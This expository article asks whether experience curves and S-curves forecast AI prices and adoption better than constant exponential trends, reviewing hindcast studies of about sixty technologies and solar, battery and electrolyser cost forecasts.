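# Do experience curves and S-curves forecast AI costs and adoption better than constant exponential rates?

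## Three ways to forecast a technology, and how to score them

Technology forecasting estimates what a technology will cost, or how many people will use it, at a later date. A common method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster fits a curve to past data and extends it into the future. The forecast's success depends heavily on the choice of curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of 25 studies, starts from the observation that no method is generally accepted as the best.

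The naive exponential is the simplest method and assumes that the average past percentage rate of change will continue. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever produced. An S-curve describes adoption that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling. The question is whether experience curves and S-curves forecast artificial intelligence (AI) better than the naive exponential does.

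A lot of money depends on which forecast is right. If a company pays $1 million a year to run a task on an AI model and the price falls tenfold every year, the same work will cost $1,000 a year after three years, and the company has little reason to hire engineers to make it cheaper. If the price halves every year instead, the work will still cost $125,000. The two forecasts differ fivefold after one year and 125-fold after three.

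### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

"The cost of AI" can mean several things, and they do not rise and fall together. One is the cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at a given date), which a developer pays before anyone can use the model. That money buys something different with every release.

The price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that this price falls five- to tenfold a year. They also found that the price of running frontier models rises three- to eighteenfold a year, because the newest models are larger and generate more text while they reason. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites raw declines in the price at fixed capability of 9-fold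 to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and attributes only about 3.2-fold a year to better algorithms.

The number of users can't exceed the number of people and firms, but spending has no such obvious limit. Spending equals price times quantity, so it can rise while prices fall, and a forecaster who gets the price right can still get spending badly wrong. If the price drops tenfold and use grows thirtyfold, for example, spending triples.

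### The naive exponential

For a cost C, the naive exponential has the formula

C(t) = C(0) × e^(μt)

where t is the number of years from now and μ is the yearly rate of change, negative when the cost falls. In plain terms, the cost falls by the same percentage every year. A product that costs $100 today and gets 20% cheaper each year will cost $80 after one year, $64 after two and about $51 after three. Applied to cost, this is the general form of Moore's law. The name comes from Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

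The same formula works for adoption with a positive μ. A service with 10 million users whose user count doubles every year would have 80 million after three years and 10.24 billion after ten, which is more people than there are on Earth. The naive exponential must therefore eventually fail for users, and a forecaster needs to judge whether it will do so within the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks).

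Forecasters estimate μ in two ways that can give different answers. They can draw the best straight line through the logarithms of all past costs and extend that line. Or they can treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, as Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, proposed:

log C(t) = log C(t−1) + μ + noise

In the random walk, each year's cost starts from the previous year's cost, so shocks accumulate. The estimate of μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm, which depends only on the first and last observations. Suppose a price runs $16, $8, $4, $4 over four years. The straight line treats the stall as temporary and gives $2.00 for the fifth year. The random walk applies the average yearly fall of 37% to the latest price and gives $2.52.

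Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used the straight line in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Recent prices had risen above the long-run trend, so this method made their forecast for solar electricity begin with a sharp one-year drop. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright observed that the cost of making an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. The law that bears Wright's name is

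C = B × x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), B is a constant and w sets how fast cost falls. The exponent is hard to read directly, so people usually quote the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, which equals 1 − 2^(−w). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a w of about 0.32. If a product costs $100 when its makers have built one million units, it costs $80 at two million, $64 at four million and about $51 at eight million.

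Each successive doubling of cumulative production is harder to achieve. At a 20% learning rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little over ten doublings, or a roughly 1,300-fold increase in cumulative production. That is easy for a product with a few thousand units in existence and close to impossible for one that every household already owns.

The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which manufacturers find savings as they work and cumulative production serves as a proxy for their accumulated effort. The same pattern could also arise because larger factories are cheaper per unit, or because research lowers costs independently of production. Lower prices can also cause higher production, by bringing in more buyers. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, listed these objections and used the name "Wright's law" partly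 to stay neutral about the cause.

Wright's law gives the cost at a certain level of cumulative production, not at a certain date. In the example above, the cost reaches $51 when cumulative production reaches eight million, which takes three years if cumulative production doubles every year and nine years if it doubles every three. The forecast is therefore conditional on production. To turn it into a dated forecast, which names a year, the forecaster also has to forecast production, and any error there carries over into the cost. The naive exponential gives a dated forecast directly.

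In practice the two laws often coincide. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows at a constant rate g and cost falls at a constant rate m, then Wright's law holds with w = m/g. For example, a product with a 20% learning rate whose cumulative production doubles every year gets 20% cheaper every year. Data from a period of steady growth therefore cannot show whether production or the passage of time caused the fall in cost.

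The forecasts diverge when production growth changes. Suppose the same product's cumulative production now doubles only every two years. After four more years, the naive exponential puts the cost at 41% of today's level (four falls of 20%), while Wright's law puts it at 64% (two falls). Lafond and colleagues showed that forecasters can estimate the learning rate more precisely when past production growth has varied more, but they found that production usually grows too smoothly for this to help much.

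Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law using the true future production figures, which is common practice and a reasonable way to test the relationship itself. But nobody forecasting in real time has those figures, so a comparison based on such a test overstates how accurate Wright's law would be for dated forecasts. Its advantage is in policy questions, such as how much cheaper a technology would become if a government paid for more of it, and even that depends on production actually causing the fall in cost.

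### S-curves

The standard S-curve is the logistic, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised in 1838 to describe population growth. It follows the equation

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the level of adoption, L is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. When y is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost a pure exponential. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))), where t0 is the date of the inflection point, at which growth is fastest. On a logistic curve this comes at exactly half the ceiling.

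The Gompertz curve, which Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 for human mortality, is y = L × exp(−e^(−k(t − t0))). Its percentage growth rate declines from the start, and its inflection point comes earlier, at about 37% of the ceiling, after which it approaches the ceiling slowly. The difference is large in practice. In the table below, all three curves start at 1% of a population and roughly double in the first year, and the two S-curves have a ceiling of 100%.

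| Years from now | Naive exponential | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% | 13% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% | 23% |
| 10 | 1,024% | 91% | 41% |

After three years, a survey could barely distinguish the two S-curves and the naive exponential. After ten years, the S-curves differ by a factor of more than two, and the exponential has long exceeded the whole population.

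Frank Bass proposed a model in 1969 that derives the S-shape from an account of why people adopt. With F as the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted,

dF/dt = [p + qF][1 − F]

The coefficient p captures people who adopt on their own initiative, and q captures people who imitate earlier adopters. If p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, adoption starts at 1 percentage point a year. Once a fifth of the market has adopted, imitation raises the rate to (0.01 + 0.08) × 0.8, or 7.2 points a year. At 90% adoption, the rate falls to 3.7 points because few people are left to adopt. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models in this family, gives the time of peak sales as (log q − log p)/(p + q), which is nine years after launch in this example. To get a number of customers, the forecaster multiplies F by the size of the eventual market, so the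 Bass model, like the others, needs a ceiling.

The Bertalanffy-Richards curve makes the logistic's symmetry adjustable by replacing the bracket in the logistic equation with 1 − (y/L)^β. Setting β to 1 gives the logistic, and a smaller β moves the inflection point earlier, towards the Gompertz shape.

For all of these curves, early data contain very little information about the ceiling. For example, two logistic curves that start at 1% with the same early growth rate, but have ceilings of 100% and 50%, reach 7.5% and 7.0% after three years and 91% and 48% after ten. Ordinary survey error would hide the difference between them in the first three years.

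Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) showed in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data can fail to determine an S-curve's ceiling even when the data contain no noise. They constructed a family of S-curves that grow as perfect exponentials until they reach half their ceilings. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest one reaches that point, and even an unlimited number of perfect measurements before then could not tell them apart. Fitting a logistic curve will always produce some estimate of the ceiling, because a logistic has only three unknowns. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty" because the ceiling comes from the formula that the forecaster picked. A similar problem can arise in practice if early adopters differ from everyone else, since data on early adopters may reveal nothing about when the rest will follow, or whether they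 will.

Sometimes an upper bound on the ceiling is known in advance. The share of households with a telephone, for example, cannot exceed 100%, but many products level off far below that.

### Hindcasts, errors and intervals

All these curves are flexible, so a close fit to past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be good. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper used an S-curve model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues described the case, the count was at least ten times as high. Wagenvoort (2026) warns against R-squared, the usual measure of fit, in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, because an S-curve nearly always fits well, which hides poor forecasts.

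Cost models have this problem too. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula from the economist William Nordhaus that combines Wright's law with Moore's law, so that cost depends on both production and time. The formula fitted past costs well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison. When production and time rise in step, their separate effects on cost are hard to distinguish, and small random variations in the data determine how much of the change is attributed to each.

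The remedy is a hindcast, in which the tester picks a past date, fits the model only to data available by then, and compares the forecast with what happened. The tester then moves the date forward a year and repeats the test. Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only the latest five yearly changes in cost. This short window leaves many years on which to score the forecasts. A hindcast imitates the position of a real forecaster, except that the tester already knows which technologies became important enough for someone to collect the data.

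Hindcasts also need a unit that stays comparable over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was much the same in 1960 as in 2020, but television sets changed considerably. AI companies charge by the token, about three quarters of an English word, and a token from a new model may accomplish far more than one from an old model. Price at fixed capability corrects for this by holding the benchmark score constant, but only for the abilities the benchmark tests.

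Researchers usually score a forecast by comparing its logarithm with that of the outcome, which measures the ratio between the two, called the factor error. If the true price is $10, a forecast of $20 is 100% too high and a forecast of $5 is only 50% too low, but each is off by a factor of two. Scoring by percentage error would therefore favour models that guess low. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) report factor errors for their adoption forecasts in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, where typical forecasts are within a factor of two of the outcome.

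Errors grow with the horizon, and for the random walk there is a formula for how quickly. If K is the typical size of the yearly noise in the logarithm of cost, N the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and h the horizon in years, then the expected squared error is

K² × (h + h²/N)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from misjudging the trend, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. For a fairly predictable technology, with noise of 0.1 and five yearly changes of data, the forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year and 1.7 after ten. With noise of 0.5, the factor is already about 3 after three years.

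A single number is therefore a poor forecast. The formula gives a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. For the noisier technology, if the noise is normally distributed and its size is known, the 90% interval at three years runs from about a sixth of the central forecast to six times it. In practice the forecaster must estimate the size of the noise, which widens the interval.

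Hindcasts can check intervals as well as central forecasts. Over many trials, about 90% of outcomes should fall inside the 90% intervals. If only 60% do, the method is overconfident, even if its central forecasts are good. Intervals can pass this test and still be too wide to plan around. For example, the 90% range that Wagenvoort and colleagues give for the world's solar generation in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a sixteenfold spread.

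## Cost forecasts tested on about sixty technologies

Engineers and planners had used Moore's law and Wright's law for decades before Nagy and colleagues made the first broad comparison of their forecasts in 2013, using yearly data on 62 technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They included every series they could find with at least ten years of unbroken data on both production and cost (or price), measured in consistent units. The longest covered 39 years. The researchers tested six formulas with different assumptions about what drives cost.

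| Formula | Cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | the passage of time |
| Wright | cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | production in the current year |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | production in the current year and cumulative production before it |
| Nordhaus | time and cumulative production |

Goddard's formula attributes falling costs to economies of scale. A factory that makes more this year has lower costs this year, regardless of how much it made in the past. The last two formulas each combine two explanations.

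### A narrow win for Wright's law

Nagy and colleagues scored the formulas with hindcasts, fitting each one to all the data before the forecast date. For the formulas that depend on production, they used the actual production figures for the forecast years.

This gave 37,745 errors for the five formulas that remained after they dropped Nordhaus's for overfitting.

Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured errors in logarithms and found that the square root of the error started at 0.16 to 0.19 and rose by 0.024 to 0.028 a year, depending on the formula. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty.

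Wright's law narrowly had the best record. On the growth of errors over time, Moore's law was at the edge of statistical rejection in favour of Wright's. Goddard's formula was clearly worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production carries some information that current annual production lacks. The gap was small, though, so economies of scale may account for a good part of what looks like learning. The data can't separate the two explanations, because that would take large drops in annual production, which very few of the 62 technologies ever had. The formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did badly at long horizons, which Nagy and colleagues attributed to its extra parameter.

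Nagy and colleagues estimated that forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The starting error for individual technologies ranged from 0.10 below the average to 0.17 above it, a spread of 0.27, compared with 0.03 between the laws. How fast the errors grew also varied far more between technologies than between laws. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were easy to forecast with any of the laws.

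### How large an error to expect

If technologies differ that much, a forecaster needs to know how wrong a forecast for a particular technology is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond worked this out for the random-walk version of Moore's law, whose error formula the previous section introduced:

expected squared error = K² × (h + h²/N)

As before, K is the yearly noise in the logarithm of cost, h the horizon in years and N the number of past yearly changes. (Farmer and Lafond write τ for h and m for N.)

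The formula above is the sum of two variances. The first comes from random yearly shocks, each with variance K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to K² × h over h years. The second comes from estimating the unknown trend as an average of N noisy changes, which gives an error with variance K²/N. That error repeats every year, so after h years it is h times as large and its variance is h² × K²/N.

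Solar modules have a K of 0.153. With five yearly cost changes to estimate the trend from and a ten-year horizon, the expected squared error is 0.0234 × (10 + 20), or about 0.70. The square root is 0.84, and e^0.84 is 2.3, so the typical forecast is too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Two-thirds of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend. More data would reduce that part, and with forty yearly changes the factor drops to 1.7.

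The same calculation, again with five changes and ten years, gives an error factor of 1.3 for beer, 3.7 for transistors and 8 for DRAM, the working memory of computers. Technologies that improve quickly also tend to be noisy. Across their sample, Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Transistors became about 145 times cheaper in a typical decade, so even a forecast that was off by a factor of 3.7 would have correctly predicted a large fall in cost. An error factor of 2.3 is more serious for solar modules, which became only a little over three times cheaper per decade.

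Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies. Basing each forecast on five yearly changes, they could make 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for at most twenty years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts. Errors also shrank as the researchers lengthened the estimation window from 4 yearly changes to 16, as expected if each technology's trend is fairly stable.

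However, the errors were larger than the simple formula implies, partly because a forecaster has to estimate K from the same few observations. With N = 5, this doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated noise. Shocks also tend to persist, so a bad year for costs makes the next year likely to be bad too. Farmer and Lafond could match the observed errors only by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs in the following year's change. On that assumption, the typical ten-year error for solar modules is a factor of about 3 instead of 2.3. The 63% is uncertain because they chose it to fit the errors, and a weighted average of estimates from the individual series gave only 25%.

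The forecasts for up to eleven years ahead were about as likely to be too high as too low. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than Moore's law predicted, although few series were long enough to test this.

### Wright's law with the true production figures

Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues extended the method to Wright's law on 51 of the same technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric cookers, whose production had not grown. They modelled yearly changes in cost, as in the random walk:

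change in log cost = −w × (change in log cumulative production) + noise

Each experience-curve forecast estimated w from five yearly changes, started from the latest observed cost, and applied the actual growth in cumulative production over the forecast period. The Moore's law forecasts used the same five changes but no data from the forecast period.

Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. The gap was widest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When Moore's law forecast a cost that was too low, Wright's law usually did too, by a similar amount. Using Wright's law to forecast the cost at a given date also requires a guess about future production, and errors in that guess could easily cancel such a small advantage. Lafond and colleagues concluded that when production growth continues as before, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate.

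### Why the two laws coincide

The near-tie follows from Sahal's identity, which takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate m and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

C = C₀ × e^(−mt)

x = x₀ × e^(gt)

The second equation gives the time needed to reach any level of production, t = log(x/x₀)/g. Substituting this into the first equation removes time altogether:

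C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with w = m/g. The derivation doesn't require production to cause the fall in cost. Any two quantities that change exponentially will have this relationship, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

The identity w = m/g is exact for perfectly smooth data, and real data come surprisingly close to it. Lafond and colleagues estimated m, g and w separately for each technology, so their estimates can be used to test the identity.

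| Technology | m | g | m/g | w, estimated directly | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |

For solar modules, dividing the rate of cost decline (0.121) by the growth rate of cumulative production (0.318) gives 0.38, the same as the direct estimate, and 1 − 2^(−0.38) gives the learning rate of 23%. Transistors and DRAM are nearly as close. Laser diodes, the small lasers in CD players, fit much less well because their production grew unevenly. Nagy and colleagues had found the same agreement across their 62 technologies, almost all of which had roughly exponential growth in cumulative production.

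The identity also helps to explain why Nordhaus's formula, which combines time and production, forecast so badly. Three different formulas fit the solar trend equally well. In the first, only time matters, and the logarithm of cost falls by 0.121 a year. In the second, only production matters, with w = 0.38. In the third, each doubling of cumulative production halves the cost (w = 1), while the passage of time raises the logarithm of cost by 0.197 a year, for the same net change of 0.197 − 0.318 = −0.121. If production growth fell by half, costs would keep falling at the same rate under the first formula, fall half as fast under the second, and rise under the third.

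### What Wright's law needs in order to win

Wright's law can forecast costs better than Moore's law only if production growth changes. Uneven growth in the past makes it easier to estimate w, the exponent in Wright's law, and a change in growth after the forecast date makes the two forecasts differ.

Lafond and colleagues' formula for the expected squared error of Wright's law shows how changes in growth affect its accuracy:

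σ² × (h + (h²/N) × R), with R = (future growth)² / (past growth² + past variance of growth)

Here σ is the yearly noise that remains after Wright's law accounts for production, and growth means the average yearly growth in log cumulative production. If growth is constant throughout, R equals 1 and the formula matches the one for Moore's law. R is smaller when past growth varied more. It is also smaller when future growth is slower, because the forecaster then extrapolates over fewer doublings of cumulative production.

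For solar modules, if production growth continues at its past average, R is about 0.85 and σ is 0.145. The typical error after ten years, estimated from five changes, is then a factor of 2.1 for Wright's law and 2.3 for Moore's law, so knowing ten years of production in advance reduces the error only slightly. If production growth halved instead, the typical error of Wright's law would fall to about 1.7, while the Moore's law forecast would be 1.8 times too low before any random error. These comparisons assume that Wright's law is true and that the forecaster knows future production.

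Large variation in the growth of cumulative production is rare because a change in one year's output has little effect on the total. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 units and planned to make 100 this year. Halving this year's output would leave the total at 1,050 instead of 1,100, less than 5% lower. In the database, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.26 for primary aluminium production but 0.04 for cumulative production. Because cumulative production grows at an almost constant rate, its effect on costs is hard to distinguish from the effect of time.

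Wright's law has its best chance of beating Moore's law on the few products whose cumulative production grew unevenly, and it doesn't do especially well there. Growth was most uneven for laser diodes, wind turbines, magnesium, titanium sponge (the raw form of the metal) and polystyrene. By Lafond and colleagues' estimates, Wright's law left a quarter less unexplained yearly noise than Moore's law for titanium, almost the same amount for magnesium, and slightly more for the other three. Five series are too few to prove much, but they don't suggest that steadier growth hides an advantage for Wright's law in the other products.

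Evidence from outside the database also counts against production as the cause of falling costs. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and others, which measured experience by patents. It found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. Because the study used patents instead of production, it tested only a variant of Wright's law.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, still rank the two laws as the best statistical methods for forecasting average costs. They expect the two laws' forecasts to diverge once the growth of solar and wind power slows, and consider it an open question which will then be more accurate. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Meng and colleagues found in 2021 that experience curves had forecast energy technology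 costs better than experts had.

### Alberth's opposite result

In an earlier paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, Alberth (2008) compared experience curves (Wright's law) with forecasts based on time and called the experience curves "vastly superior". The sample and method differed from those of the later studies.

Alberth's 2007 working paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve*, tested experience-curve forecasts on twelve technologies, including solar modules, DRAM, laser diodes, the Ford Model T and Brazilian ethanol. Starting with the first two observations, Alberth fitted a straight line to the logarithms of price and cumulative production and forecast the price after one to six more doublings of cumulative production, then added the next observation and repeated the process. One doubling usually took two to six years. The data allowed up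 to 130 forecasts one doubling ahead, but only four technologies had enough history for forecasts six doublings ahead.

The forecasts were about right on average when errors were measured in logarithms, but too low on average in dollars. If half of all outcomes were double the forecast and the other half were half of it, the logarithmic errors would cancel, but the average outcome would be 1.25 times the forecast because the overruns would be larger in dollars than the savings. Planners who use an experience curve's central forecast will therefore tend to budget too little.

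Good price forecasts also did not guarantee good forecasts of the total subsidy a technology needs before it can compete. For gas-fired power plants, prices two doublings ahead were within about 20% of the forecast, but the estimated cost of reaching a target price was wrong by a factor of ten or more at some dates. Small errors in the learning rate affect that cost much more than the price.

One likely reason Alberth's comparison came out so differently is the choice of products. Alberth concentrated on technologies that were still growing, nearly all with enough data for at least three doublings, whereas the later studies included many mature chemicals whose production grew by a steady few per cent a year. The laws can't be told apart when growth is steady.

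The fitting method probably matters too. Early in a product's life, cumulative production doubles quickly and prices often fall quickly, and later both slow down. A time trend fitted to the whole history keeps some of the early speed and forecasts prices that are too low. An experience curve adjusts, since slower production growth means a slower fall in cost. Lafond and colleagues based each forecast on only the latest five changes, so the early years no longer affected their time trend. This made their test harder for Wright's law than one using the whole history, but closer to what a sensible user of Moore's law would do.

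The three later studies are a better guide than Alberth's for choosing between a recent trend and an experience curve. But Alberth's result is a fair reason not to extend a time trend from a product's first few years.

### The limits of the database

The three large studies drew on nearly the same data, the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement across three independent samples would be.

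Many of the figures are prices, which can differ from costs for years because a company may sell below cost to build a market or keep prices high after its costs have fallen. Alberth describes the pattern that the Boston Consulting Group identified in the 1960s, in which producers keep their early savings until competition forces a sudden price drop. In a price series, that drop would look like a burst of technical progress. The milk and car series contain only a measure of performance, not costs.

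Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, a category that includes metals such as aluminium, and only four as computer hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, so those series stop before the 1973 oil crisis drove up the price of their raw materials. A test that included the following decade would probably have shown larger errors.

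The series also come from published experience curves, and researchers are more likely to publish a curve when cost falls neatly with production. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative. Any bias from this selection should favour Wright's law, which makes its narrow margin less impressive.

Wright's law uses cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, but records seldom go back to the first unit. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing production by dividing output in the first recorded year by its growth rate. If a factory made 100 units that year and output grew by 10% a year, they assumed it had already made 1,000. The correction is very large for slow-growing products. Milk production grew by 0.8% a year, so the assumed earlier production is 125 times the first recorded year's output. The resulting learning rate for milk is 83%, though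 its cumulative production doubles only about once a century.

Finally, the sample consists of successful technologies. The economist William Nordhaus, in Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors*, warned that the laws work almost by definition only for technologies that survive, and so can't predict the path of very young ones. Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further, from 66 technologies to 53, by removing those whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included crude oil, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. They judged this from the full series, which a forecaster in the early years of nuclear power, for example, would not have had.

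## Solar panels and batteries

Experience curves owe their reputation more to solar panels and lithium-ion batteries than to any other products. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar electricity has become more than a thousand times cheaper since its first commercial use in 1958. The costs of solar power, wind power and batteries each fell by roughly 10% a year over several decades, while coal, oil and gas cost about the same, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago.

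Production grew even faster than costs fell. Growth in the world's solar generation averaged 44% a year for thirty years, so annual output doubled about every two years. Lithium-ion battery output rose by 30% a year between 1995 and 2018, while costs fell by 12% a year. By Sahal's identity, the battery figures imply a learning rate of about 29%, against 23% for solar panels. The same calculation for solar electricity gives only about 18%. The cost of electricity also includes installation and interest payments, which may not fall as fast as the price of panels.

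### Solar forecasts from around 2010

Nagy and colleagues ended their 2013 paper with a forecast for electricity from household solar systems. They extended the naive exponential trend in data from 1977 to 2009 and got 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The ranges show the size of a typical error and are not prediction intervals, so an outcome outside them would not by itself discredit the method.

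The two central figures imply that costs would fall by roughly 10% a year in the 2020s. This was a fairly bold forecast at the time, because solar costs had recently risen and coal power, the cheapest alternative, cost about 5 cents. But progress sped up, and Way and colleagues found that the cost of building solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020.

They compared that outcome with 2,905 projections from nine teams that run integrated assessment models, which are large simulations of the economy, energy system and climate. Governments and the United Nations' climate panel rely on these models. The average projected fall in solar system costs was 2.6% a year over the decade, and no projection was as high as 6%. The table shows the 2020 costs that these yearly rates imply.

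| Yearly fall in cost, 2010–2020 | Cost in 2020 as a share of 2010 | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average model projection) | 77% | 3.9 |
| 6% (above every model projection) | 54% | 2.7 |
| 10% (Nagy and colleagues' trend) | 35% | 1.8 |
| 15% (outcome) | 20% | 1 |

The trend would have missed by a factor of 1.8, which is an ordinary error, since Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 2.3 to 3 for solar modules. The comparison is approximate because the trend is for household electricity and the outcome is the cost to build systems.

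An experience curve also forecast solar costs well. In 2010, a group that included Doyne Farmer, a co-author of the papers by Nagy and by Way, published a forecast of 2020 solar costs based on Wright's law. According to Way and colleagues, it came far closer than any projection from the integrated assessment models or the International Energy Agency. One published success is weak evidence, though, because failed forecasts are less likely to be remembered.

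Many of the models that did so badly include Wright's law, but their programmers add limits to it, such as a floor on the cost of solar power and a cap on how fast it can spread. They do this because many of the models calculate the cheapest mix of technologies assuming perfect knowledge of the future, and with an unrestricted learning rate a model may build solar plants faster than anyone could in reality. But nobody knows where the limits should be, and real costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. The errors in these projections therefore mostly reflect the limits and are weak evidence against the experience curve.

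The modelling teams can fairly reply that their projections are scenarios under stated assumptions, not forecasts, but people use them to plan. *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent collection of such projections, notes that many are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

### Hindcasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers

Way and colleagues also ran hindcasts on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen). They used the model of yearly changes that Lafond and Bailey's team had tested, and calculated a 95% interval for each later cost. They assumed that 19% of each year's random shock carries over into the next year. This was the average from the earlier study, which they used because the series were too short to estimate a separate carry-over for each technology.

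For solar, wind and batteries, most of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate because the cost record was short and erratic, but their intervals were also wider. This suggests that the method estimates its own uncertainty well. It is weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because wide intervals are easy to hit and the forecasts used the true production figures. A real forecast would also have to predict production, and most energy models have greatly underestimated how much solar capacity the world would install.

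Forecasters of electrolyser costs must also decide whose production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* shows that different but defensible choices give very different forecasts even when the learning rate is the same. Suppose a new electrolyser design costs $100 per unit of capacity, has a learning rate of 20%, and grows from 0.1 to 1 gigawatt of cumulative production. If its makers learn only from their own design, cumulative production doubles 3.3 times and the cost falls to $48. If the design shares its experience with 9.9 gigawatts of older ones, the total rises only from 10 to 10.9 gigawatts and the cost falls only to $97. Forecasters face the same choice for solar panels and batteries, but there they can at least use decades of data to check which definition has worked.

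Wright's law needs a production path to forecast costs, so Way and colleagues use three scenarios. In the fastest, solar, wind and batteries grow somewhat more slowly than their long-term rates for about a decade and largely replace fossil fuels within twenty years. The 95% interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 in this scenario is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. The top of that range is twenty times the bottom, compared with 5.5 times for their oil forecast of $20 to $110 a barrel. Even the top of the solar range is low enough to matter for policy. Way and colleagues estimate an 80% chance that the fast scenario costs less overall than staying with fossil fuels, before counting any damage from climate change.

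### Experts against formulas

Instead of extending a curve, forecasters can ask people who know the technology. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. Expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists give a best guess and a range for a future cost. The researchers studied six energy technologies for which they had both surveys and observed costs. For each one, they also used Wright's law and Moore's law to make forecasts from past data, starting in various past years. They then compared the experts' forecasts and the model forecasts with costs in 2019.

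The formulas' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The experts had been overconfident. In a separate set of 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, Meng and colleagues found that experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the formulas.

However, every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues put this down to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. That explanation is plausible, and it means the six results are not independent tests. Laura Diaz Anadon, a co-author, stressed in the research centre CMCC's announcement of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that it covered one period and a group of correlated technologies.

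Wind power costs also fell much faster in the five years after 2015 than specialists surveyed that year had predicted. When researchers repeated the survey, respondents lowered their forecasts, as *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports. Social pressure may partly explain experts' caution. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, a researcher named Gambhir said that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar power costs have fallen that fast.

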